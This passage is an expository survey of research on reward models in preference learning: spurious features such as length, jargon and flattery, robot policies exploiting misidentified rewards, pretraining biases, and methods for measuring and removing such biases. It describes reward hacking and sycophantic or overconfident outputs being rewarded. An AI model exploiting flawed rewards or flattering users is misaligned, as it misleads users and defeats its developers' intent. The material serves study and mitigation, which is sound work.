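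In Moya and colleagues' formula, two effects determine the weight on a spurious feature such as length. Winners are longer on average, which raises the weight. Length also correlates with the true causes, and the reward for those causes already explains some of the winners' extra length, which lowers the weight. The effects cancel when the true causes account for exactly as much extra length as the winners have. A little algebra shows that this happens in every dataset whose labels follow the Bradley-Terry model in features that the reward model can measure, including the example with b = 0. Moya and colleagues, however, treat it as a special case that almost never occurs among all possible datasets.

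So the theorem applies when people's choices depart from the Bradley-Terry model, as they probably always do to some degree. Suppose the better response in each pair leads by 1 point of quality in half the pairs and by 3 points in the other half, and labellers choose it 88 per cent of the time in both halves. No single score can reproduce this, because the two gaps would have to be equal, but three gaps of 1 point must add up to one gap of 3. If the better response is again longer in 80 per cent of pairs, the best-fitting reward with a term proportional to quality also adds about 0.33 for length. The quality term underestimates how often labellers choose the better response when the gap is small, and the length term makes up part of the shortfall.

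In one experiment, Moya and colleagues trained a neural network on synthetic features, then tested it on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed. It chose the better option only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. According to their summary of the work, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, this figure did not improve as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

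They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to choose between hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but irrelevant details such as the street number and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with a hotel's true value. The model chose correctly 92 per cent of the time on test data that kept this correlation, 74 per cent on data without it and 64 per cent on data that reversed it. At a correlation of 0.99 there is also very little overlap, so the hotel result does not show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the form of the labels.

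### Why held-out accuracy hides the fault

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. In the first example, the model that measures only length agrees with 72.8 per cent of held-out labels. That would not look suspicious, since the 52-billion-parameter reward model that Sharma and colleagues used for comparison agreed with about 72 per cent of human choices. But when the correct response is the shorter one, the length model agrees with labellers only 12 per cent of the time.

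Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured a similar effect with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating. In each pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher true reward as preferred and broke ties at random. They then selected four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following. The reward models received a numerical summary of each text from Llama-3-8B but not the ratings.

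Each model had two test sets. One had the same correlation as the model's training data. In the other, every pair contained one response that was more truthful and one that followed instructions better, which gave a correlation of −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
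| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered the score by 1.7 points on similar pairs and by 6.7 points on reversed ones. A developer who looked only at the middle column would see almost no problem. The third row is the most realistic, because the correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. The 4.8-point gap in the first row has a different cause. The two qualities probably partly offset each other in the reversed pairs, which leaves a smaller difference in reward.

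Both qualities count towards the true reward here, so neither is spurious. The error lies in how the reward model divides credit between them. If one response is better on both qualities, any two positive weights will favour it, so only pairs in which the qualities conflict can expose a bad division. For normally distributed differences with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

P(qualities conflict) = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ) / π

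Truthfulness and instruction-following favour different responses in 50 per cent of pairs when their correlation, ρ, is 0, but in only 14 per cent when ρ is 0.9. At ρ = 0.9, a reward model that measured truthfulness perfectly and ignored instruction-following, which carries three quarters of the weight, would still choose the right response in 89 per cent of held-out pairs. It would be right in only a quarter of the pairs in which the two qualities conflict.

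Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the drop in accuracy to the shortage of conflicting pairs, which makes the fitted weights sensitive to a few unusual examples. If they are right, a larger dataset should help. But the labels followed the ratings exactly except in ties, so accuracy below 70 per cent suggests that the reward models were also poor at detecting the two qualities, which a larger dataset might not fix. All four training sets were the same size, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

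### Accurate rewards and failed policies in simulated robots

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is an early controlled study of the problem. It uses simulated robot tasks in which the true reward is a known formula. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a person's arm.

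The researchers recorded behaviour ranging from expert to random and used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs of recordings. They fitted a reward model to the labels, trained a policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
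| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy above the better one. Reinforcement learning had therefore correctly optimized the reward it was given, and the error was in the reward itself.

In Reacher, the recordings contained a slight correlation between fast joint movement and high reward. The policy folded its arm and spun at speeds absent from the recordings. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the recordings, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both.

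The Feeding error involved a relevant feature, the spoon's position. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face, so moving it further in one direction usually brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The recordings lacked overlap within this single feature because they contained too few spoon positions beyond the mouth.

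Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions one at a time:

- Distractor features: Reacher's true reward depends only on the arm's distance from the target and the force it uses. Removing other inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, improved the policy dramatically, and each extra distractor made it worse. This did not help in Feeding, where the misleading feature was one of the true causes.
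- Label noise: Simulated labellers who sometimes made mistakes or ignored pairs of bad recordings led to much worse policies, while held-out accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5 per cent accuracy on validation data produced worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent.
- Partial observability: When the reward model for Feeding had no information about where the food was, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

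The third result closely matches the length example, because the reward model used measurable features in place of a cause it could not measure. A policy with the same missing information still succeeded 99 per cent of the time when trained on the true reward, so only the reward model, not the robot, needed to observe the food.

Label noise has a more surprising effect. Labellers in the length example make mistakes 12 per cent of the time, yet a reward model that can judge correctness still does not reward length. In the robot tasks, one kind of noisy labeller got fewer than 3 per cent of pairs wrong. Noise did the most damage when combined with distractors, so it may matter mainly when the reward model already has misleading features to rely on.

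A cause can also be hard for a reward model to learn even when the inputs contain all the necessary information. For example, scratching requires touching the right place, moving far enough from the last point of contact and not pressing too hard. The reward model did not learn this combination even with more data and larger networks. Adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred sharply improved the policy.

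More comparisons helped in some tasks. In Feeding, success rose from 5.7 per cent with 780 comparisons to 43.7 per cent with 7,140 and 60.3 per cent with 52,326. In HalfCheetah, the true reward depends almost entirely on a simulated animal's forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. With the largest dataset, this was enough for the reward model to correctly rank the expert above the policy trained on the learned reward. That policy's remaining weakness came from reinforcement learning.

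These robot experiments differ greatly from language model training, because the labels came from a formula and the reward networks were small and started from random weights. The warning about accuracy still applies to language models, since the researchers knew the true reward and could confirm that a reward model with almost perfect held-out accuracy was wrong.

### The same method with different random seeds

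In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied which feature a reward model learns when more than one fits the data. They built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate spurious correlations. "Offline" means that the reward model learns from behaviour recorded in advance, so the policy cannot supply new examples that would expose a mistake.

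In three tasks, the agent has to walk to a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, still water is a good sign that it has arrived. A reward model may therefore learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by standing anywhere. One task adds obstacles that block the agent at random, so its recordings more often show still water away from the goal.

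In the other three tasks, the goal has a misleading location or colour 90 per cent of the time in training. For example, the agent has to find a door that is usually in the upper wall during training but can be in any wall during testing.

Chen and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds, which change chance elements of training such as the network's starting weights. Standard preference learning gave very uneven results, with an average return of 8.7 and a standard deviation of 12.8 in a task with a lava barrier. They found that the deciding factor was how often the reward model learned the spurious goal. Their own method, which selects the comparisons expected to be most informative, averaged 17.7 on the same task with a standard deviation of 2.0. Five seeds per task provide fairly weak statistical evidence for their method's advantage, but the wide spread among standard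 runs is what one would expect when several rewards fit the labels about equally well and chance decides between them.

### Biases inherited from pretraining

A reward model for language starts as a copy of a language model, so it already represents some features more strongly than others and may favour them when the labels are ambiguous. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect by comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma.

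In exhaustive token search, a reward model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it finds the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers without depending on what a policy writes. Earlier work used this method to compare two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

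To check whether this pattern was general, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing. They used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value: agency, which covers individual goals (such as "success" and "capability"), and communion, which covers relationships (such as "love" and "friends"). Models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than models based on Gemma did, while the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. These differences were of medium size, and they reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

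The same difference was present in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. Llama assigned relatively higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both in their instruction-tuned versions and in the original pretrained ones. To compare the whole vocabulary, the researchers gave each token the score

½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The second factor shows which model favours the token. The first reduces the influence of tokens that neither model is likely to produce, which can otherwise have huge log-ratios. "Freedom" came out as the token that most favoured Llama, and "Love" was second from the other end, behind only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

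Published reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used identical data and settings for both and saved the reward models every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed early and levelled off about a third of the way through training. The remaining gap cannot come from the labels, because both models were trained on the same ones.

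They repeated the training with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset. The choice of dataset made little difference, but more comparisons reduced the gap, and it took about 100,000 to overcome most of it. That threshold may not hold for other base models or values. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between them and either of the others. A large gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may have preserved its biases too.

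These experiments show that a reward can come from something other than the labels, but not that the reward is mistaken, since neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer. One-word answers may also exaggerate the effect, because ordinary preference data probably contain few comparisons relevant to them. Longer responses give a reward model more information. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of several tokens, but these answers were still far shorter than a typical chatbot response.

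## Measuring which features change a reward model's score

A reward model that agrees with most held-out labels may still reward the wrong features, so researchers need to test features directly. The simplest test is to sort responses by whether they have a feature, such as a positive tone, and compare the mean rewards of the two groups. This comparison can show a large effect for a feature that the reward model ignores.

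Suppose a reward model deducts 0.5 points from any review that contains typos, and sentiment has no effect on the score. In a set of film reviews, 60 per cent of the negative reviews and 20 per cent of the positive ones contain typos. Positive reviews then score 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.2 points higher on average. If typos were equally common in both groups, the same reward model would give both groups the same average score.

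### The average treatment effect of a feature

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define a feature's effect by comparing each response with another version of itself. Let Y(1) be a response with the feature and Y(0) the same response without it. The average treatment effect (ATE) on the reward is

ATE = E[r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0))]

This average can hide large differences between responses. Suppose headings raise a long answer's score by 1 point and lower a short answer's score by 1 point. Suppose also that 80 per cent of answers with headings are long, compared with 20 per cent of those without. The average effect is then 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 among answers with headings (the average treatment effect on the treated, or ATT) and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 among answers without them (the effect on the untreated, or ATU). If half of all answers have headings, the ATE is zero.

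A developer needs the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) to find out whether the policy's existing headings raise its reward, and the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) to find out whether adding headings to responses that lack them would raise it.

"All else held fixed" is also vague. Lengthening an answer means adding particular words, and the effect on the score depends on which words are added. Similarly, asking a rewriter to make an answer more helpful is a different treatment from asking it to make the answer more helpful by adding relevant information.

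### Rewriting every response twice

A dataset contains only one version of each response, so Reber and colleagues have GPT-4o write the other. They tell it to flip the feature and change nothing else, but it often corrects typos and tidies the formatting anyway. Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), removes the effect of such changes with a second rewrite:

1. Rewrite the response to flip the feature.
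2. Rewrite the result to flip the feature back.
3. Score both rewrites, and subtract the reward of the one without the feature from the reward of the one with it.
4. Average these differences over the responses that originally had the feature to get the ATT, and over those that lacked it to get the ATU. Weight the two by group size to get the ATE.

In the film review example, sentiment has no effect on the reward, and fixing typos raises it by 0.5. A negative review with typos might score as follows.

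| Version | Sentiment | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 2.0 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 2.5 |
| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 2.5 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.5 for positive sentiment. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, zero.

For a positive review with typos, the single rewrite errs in the opposite direction, giving −0.5. If the two groups have the same size and typo rate, these errors cancel in the ATE, but the ATT and ATU are still wrong. The single rewrite therefore distorts the ATE most when typos correlate with sentiment, which is also when comparing group means fails.

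Reber and colleagues give a real example of the same pattern. They added typos to a review that began with a vowel, and it scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The score stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel. The first rewrite alone would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points.

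### When the rewriting errors cancel

Reber and colleagues proved that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unintended changes, U, follow the same distribution in both directions. The second is that the reward is a sum, r = a(W, Z) + b(U), where W is the feature and Z is everything the rewriter leaves alone. The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

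a(1, Z) − a(0, Z) + E[b(U)] − E[b(U)] = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z)

The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers offer the theorem only as proof that the approach can work.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter makes different mistakes in each direction. In one published example, GPT-4o made a response negative by changing "able to" to "unable to" in a statement about what a criminal justice degree can do. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when the second rewrite restored the meaning. RATE counts the whole 0.07 difference as an effect of sentiment, although the factual claim changed too.

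Unintended changes can also accumulate. If each rewrite polishes the text and adds 0.1 points to its score, the second rewrite gains 0.1 points more than the first. This makes the ATT 0.1 too high and the ATU 0.1 too low. The two errors cancel in the ATE only if half the responses have the feature.

The second assumption fails if, for example, typos lower the reward model's score more in a negative review than in a positive one. RATE would then measure the effect of sentiment in clean text, which may differ from its effect in the original reviews.

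Reber and colleagues tested the method in three settings:

- Typos and vowels: They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The true effect of the opening letter should be close to zero. As they added more typos, the comparison of means and the single rewrite both drifted further below zero, while RATE stayed near it.
- Length and sentiment: They treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model, since its score should not depend on length. They then made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The comparison of means changed greatly, the single rewrite drifted slightly and RATE did not move.
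- Helpfulness and complexity: They varied the correlation between these two qualities in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The true effect of helpfulness should be positive and constant, but its size is unknown. The comparison of means rose with the correlation. Both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, RATE more so.

The typo test is a favourable one because GPT-4o corrects almost all typos when rewriting in either direction, which automatically satisfies the first assumption. None of the three tests involves a feature like sycophancy, where the rewriter has to change the substance of an answer.

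Across several real reward models that ranked highly on a public benchmark, comparing means gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of these models may be mainly an artefact of comparing means. They also tested a reward model that its developers had designed to correct length bias in an earlier one. Measured with RATE, it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

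Even a careful edit changes incidental wording along with the feature. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and Goldberg, 2026) studied this problem in language models generally. Changing only the patient's gender altered a model's answer to 14.9 per cent of questions in a medical exam dataset, but Yang and colleagues argue that this figure alone does not show that the model is especially sensitive to gender. They propose paraphrasing the same texts, changing a similar number of tokens, and testing whether the targeted edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase. With this baseline, they still found a clear gender bias in a different task, classifying people's occupations from biographies.

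A baseline of this kind matters most for measures that count how often a score or choice changes, because random changes in wording add to the count. Their effects tend to cancel out in an average of signed differences, such as the ATE.

### Comparing reward models with people

Measuring a feature's effect on the reward does not require human judgements. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) added them to find out whether people respond to the same features. The paper covers length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

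For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to amplify the feature, and then rewrite it again to reduce the feature. As in RATE, they compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then scored the pairs with four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference data from the developer Skywork.

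They report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the amplified version, y′, above the other version, y. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority disagree:

Skew = (1/N) Σ 1[r(x, y′) > r(x, y)]

Miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[r(x, y′) > r(x, y)] − 1[people prefer y′]|

The symbol 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Skew ignores the size of the difference, so a reward model that gave every list an extra 0.01 points could have a skew of 100 per cent and an ATE of only 0.01.

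Averaged over the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4 per cent of pairs. Having more of a feature had a mean correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but the opposite signs matter more, because they show that on average the models gave higher scores to the version with more of the feature while people slightly preferred the version with less.

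A skew figure means little without the human figure for comparison. Reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5 per cent of the time, which is close to even, but people chose it only 20.9 per cent of the time. Reward models chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. On sycophancy, the reward models were close to people, but three language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the sycophantic version 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

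Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the human judgements. The researchers scored agreement on each pair as 1 if all three annotators agreed and 2/3 if they split two to one. Annotators choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time and average 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 75 per cent. Agreement was 71.9 per cent for length and 74.1 per cent for sycophancy, so the majority vote is a weak standard for those two features. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7 per cent, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves and may have recognised which version they had made vague.

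The rewriting instructions may also violate RATE's first assumption. GPT-4o had to make answers vaguer by touching briefly on a wider range of topics, and more specific by going deeper into the single most relevant one. These edits are not exact opposites, so their side effects may differ. The paper's appendix also prints the instruction for removing sycophancy where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if the researchers used that instruction, the figures for structure would not measure the effect of structure.

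### Where the preference came from

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. Annotators may have liked these features, or the responses that had them may have been better in other ways.

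The controlled pairs help separate the two explanations. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time, and people chose it about as often. This suggests that people like structure for its own sake, and that the training labels taught the reward models a real preference. But when GPT-4o added jargon to an otherwise similar answer, people usually rejected the version with jargon. Jargon may have won slightly more often than not in the training data because knowledgeable answers contain more of it. A reward model that could not judge knowledge well would then reward jargon, much as the reward model in the earlier example rewarded length.

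This comparison is imperfect because the two sets of judgements came from different people and prompts, and GPT-4o may have added jargon more clumsily than a knowledgeable writer would. When the researchers fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs that penalised each feature, skew fell for all five, so the scores do respond to training data. But the models had already finished their original training, so the experiment does not show that imbalances in the original data caused the original preferences.

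### Why an effect is not yet an error

Of the five biases, structure had the largest skew for the reward models but the lowest miscalibration against the human standard, at roughly 15 per cent. Someone who looked only at the effect on the score would have called it the worst bias.

A reward model can have low miscalibration without being able to tell when a list is appropriate. Two judges who each independently chose the structured version 89.5 per cent of the time would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105 = 19 per cent of pairs, and the reward models' disagreement rate was only a little lower. The questions were also single sentences, and people might prefer prose in a long argument.

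Whether an effect is desirable can depend on the prompt. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) measured the effect of list formatting on the scores of a leading Skywork reward model. The effect was indistinguishable from zero (0.02 points) over a broad mixture of prompts, but 2.3 points for requests for a how-to guide. Instructions are often easier to follow as a list, so a developer may want the effect on those requests.

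Calling an effect an error therefore requires a standard from outside the reward model. The human majority is one option, but the majority can also be wrong. For example, a reward model that preferred flattering responses exactly as often as people do would have no excess skew for sycophancy.

Correctness is a firmer standard for questions with known answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with three answers each: a concise correct answer, a correct answer padded to more than twice that length, and a wrong answer. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

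All five models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but chose it much more often when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create a bias against them.

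Fein and colleagues also tested hedging, such as opening an answer with "I'm not entirely sure". They argue that a correct answer should score highest when stated directly, and a wrong answer should score higher when hedged. All five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. Rewarding confidence is clearly an error here, because the models also rewarded it in false answers.

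### Searching for features that nobody has named

The tests described so far require someone to choose the features in advance. Christian and colleagues' exhaustive token search avoids this but covers only one-token answers. Newer methods use language models to propose features of full responses.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy sample responses to prompts on a single topic and score them with the reward model. A language model reads the results and suggests features that are more common in high-scoring responses. Other language models then write versions of each response with and without the feature. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but makes a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the response. The researchers keep the strongest candidates, generate variations on them and repeat the process.

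The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them passed a statistical test on new prompts. For example, on political questions, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. The search reached this feature because one sampled response happened to contain a typo, which led the language model to suggest spelling mistakes, then repeated words, extra spacing and finally triple spaces. The reward model also favoured made-up quotations from officials about events that never happened. In a more general test, invented details raised the score by 2.5 points, but the judge chose the response containing them only 16 per cent of the time.

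This approach can miss some biases. When the researchers planted biases in a reward model, the first step usually missed a feature that almost all or almost none of the sampled responses had. The approach would also miss a bias that the judge shares. The language models used as judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did, so a language model may be a poor standard for sycophancy.

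*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to propose reasons why a reward model scored one response higher than another, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." A second language model adds the named feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer passing explanations to failing ones.

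In the best case, 48.44 per cent of explanations passed both tests, compared with 35.57 per cent for GPT-4o without this training. If edits raised or lowered the reward at random, 25 per cent would pass both. The true baseline may be higher, because a response that scored unusually well partly through lucky wording will tend to lose reward after any edit, and one that scored unusually badly will tend to gain. Researchers could use paraphrases like those of Yang and colleagues to measure how often this happens.

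Passing both tests doesn't guarantee that the explanation is right either. One prompt asked why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response said that they have wings or the ability to fly. The proposed explanation was that the higher-scoring response answered directly before giving context. To add this feature, the editing model inserted "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of the lower-scoring response, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the inserted sentence also corrected a false claim, which may be why the reward rose.

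To look for biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by a reward model based on Mistral 7B. They kept explanations that passed both tests in pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label, and GPT-5.5 combined these into six biases:

- padding an answer with redundant text
- using polished, prestigious language
- repeating the user's own context back to them
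- broadening the answer beyond the question
- sounding more decisive than the evidence warrants
- adding precise-looking uncertainty figures

The filter can still pick out harmless features, because a reward model may respond to one in a pair where a different feature caused its disagreement with a person. Showing people the edited versions, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, would test whether they object to the feature itself.

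The researchers also suspected most of the six from the start. The prompt that produced the explainer's first training examples lists unnecessary length, redundancy, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts. About a fifth of the training data came from two collections built around reward hacking, one of which was Bharadwaj and colleagues' set of rewrites. Their instruction for sycophancy mentions mirroring the user's language, which is close to repeating the user's context, and their version of vagueness resembles broadening the answer. Precise-looking uncertainty is the most likely of the six to be a new finding. RewardExplainer mainly turns known suspicions into specific, testable descriptions, and fine-tuning on examples built from those descriptions made the reward models more robust on two bias benchmarks.

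Triple spacing is a better example of a feature nobody thought to test, but it may never matter in practice, because a policy that never writes triple spaces cannot earn reward for them during training. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge that a policy may not learn some of the biases they found, because the rewarded text is so different from what the policy normally writes.

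## Training reward models to ignore features that should not count

Researchers who find that a reward model favours length or flattery can try to train the preference out of it. They may add a penalty to the loss, change the training pairs, or split the network's internal representation so that the score depends on only part of it. The aim in each case is counterfactual invariance, which means that the score stays the same when one feature changes and everything else stays fixed. In the notation of Wang and colleagues,

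r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

where T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been if the feature Z had the value z. If Z is an opening phrase such as "Yes, you are right.", an invariant reward model gives an answer the same score with the phrase and without it.

### Penalising scores that vary with a feature

Checking this definition directly requires counterfactual pairs, which Wang and colleagues consider very hard to make. For example, a 100-word response has no obvious 50-word version that is otherwise the same. They therefore rely on a consequence of invariance that can be tested on ordinary data. If their causal graph is right, an invariant reward model's scores are statistically independent of the feature, so when the feature is length, long and short responses have the same distribution of scores.

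To enforce this, they sort the responses into bins by length (or whatever the feature is) and add a penalty for every pair of bins whose scores are distributed differently:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′), summed over pairs of bins

Here Pₘ is the distribution of scores in bin m, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between two distributions in the average of any function from a large family. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of bins. In an experiment on demographic discrimination, Wang and colleagues used 60 bins, which make 1,770 pairs.

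Independence is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point to long answers and subtracts 1 point from short ones for cooking prompts, and does the opposite for law prompts. If the two topics are equally common, long and short answers have identical score distributions and the penalty is zero. But changing any answer from short to long, or from long to short, would still change its score by 2 points.

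### Why the right penalty depends on the causal graph

The penalty can also apply to a reward model that has learned exactly the right reward. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the correct response is longer in 80 per cent of pairs, and the ideal reward gives 2 points for correctness and none for length. Longer responses then average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points and shorter ones 0.4. This reward is counterfactually invariant to length but not independent of it, because correctness and length are correlated in the data. To make the averages equal while still giving 2 points for correctness, the reward model would have to deduct 1.2 points from each longer response.

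Wang and colleagues assume in their graph that the part of a response that length does not affect is independent of length. This rules out any factor, such as prompt difficulty or the base policy's ability, that influences both.

They also tested a conditional version of the penalty, which compares bins separately within the chosen responses and within the rejected ones. If labellers always choose the correct response, every chosen response in the example earns 2 points and every rejected one earns 0, whatever its length. The conditional penalty is therefore zero for the ideal reward.

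The conditional penalty fails in a different case. Suppose length is unrelated to correctness, but labellers like both, with log-odds of 2 for correctness and 0.5 for length. A short incorrect response is seldom chosen, so among the chosen responses 92 per cent of the shorter ones are correct, against 84 per cent of the longer ones. Selecting on the label creates a correlation between length and correctness that is absent from the responses as a whole. The conditional penalty would therefore penalise the ideal reward, while the unconditional penalty would not.

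Veitch and colleagues (2021) introduced this definition of counterfactual invariance in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They also argued that different causal structures call for different penalties. A developer therefore has to know how the feature came to be correlated with the label before choosing a penalty.

The phrase experiment fits this analysis well. Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." after the labels were fixed, so the label caused the phrase, whereas the arrow in their graph runs the other way. Among chosen responses, the phrase is unrelated to quality, so the conditional penalty is the right one. In the pooled data, 80 per cent of responses with the phrase are chosen ones, so the unconditional penalty punishes a reward model whose scores depend only on quality.

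After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 used the phrase on 92.67 per cent of prompts with a standard reward model, 62.64 per cent with the unconditional penalty and 19.78 per cent with the conditional penalty.

These figures exaggerate the change in behaviour, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If a policy used the phrase at the same rate on every prompt, a result of 19.78 per cent would mean it used the phrase in 96.8 per cent of responses, down from 99.8 per cent. If the rate varied between prompts, the real average could be much lower, but this measure cannot show whether it was.

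In every prompt in the experiment, the user suggests the correct answer and says they are unsure, so "Yes, you are right." is an accurate and fair reply. The experiment tests whether the penalty can remove a habitual phrase. Testing for sycophancy would also require prompts in which the user is wrong.

Wang and colleagues' experiment on reviews shows that the penalty can have a downside. They altered three review datasets so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food, then trained policies to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table shows results for Yelp and the film site IMDB, each averaged over three concepts. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept. Bias measures how far the concept alone pushes the policy towards one answer. The table ignores the sign of the bias, and zero is best.

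| | Standard | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, accuracy | 70.1% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Yelp, bias | 13.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| IMDB, accuracy | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
| IMDB, bias | 18.2 | 11.7 | 6.2 |

On IMDB, the conditional penalty gave the lowest bias, but accuracy fell close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A policy that guesses has no bias, so bias and accuracy need to be read together. Wang and colleagues leave the trade-off to future work.

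### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Changing the training data avoids the need to name and penalise each feature. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) divides the causes of a label into a contextual signal, which depends on how well a response answers its prompt, and artefacts, such as bold text and stock openings, which depend on the responses alone. The aim is to remove the arrow from artefacts to the label in the paper's causal graph.

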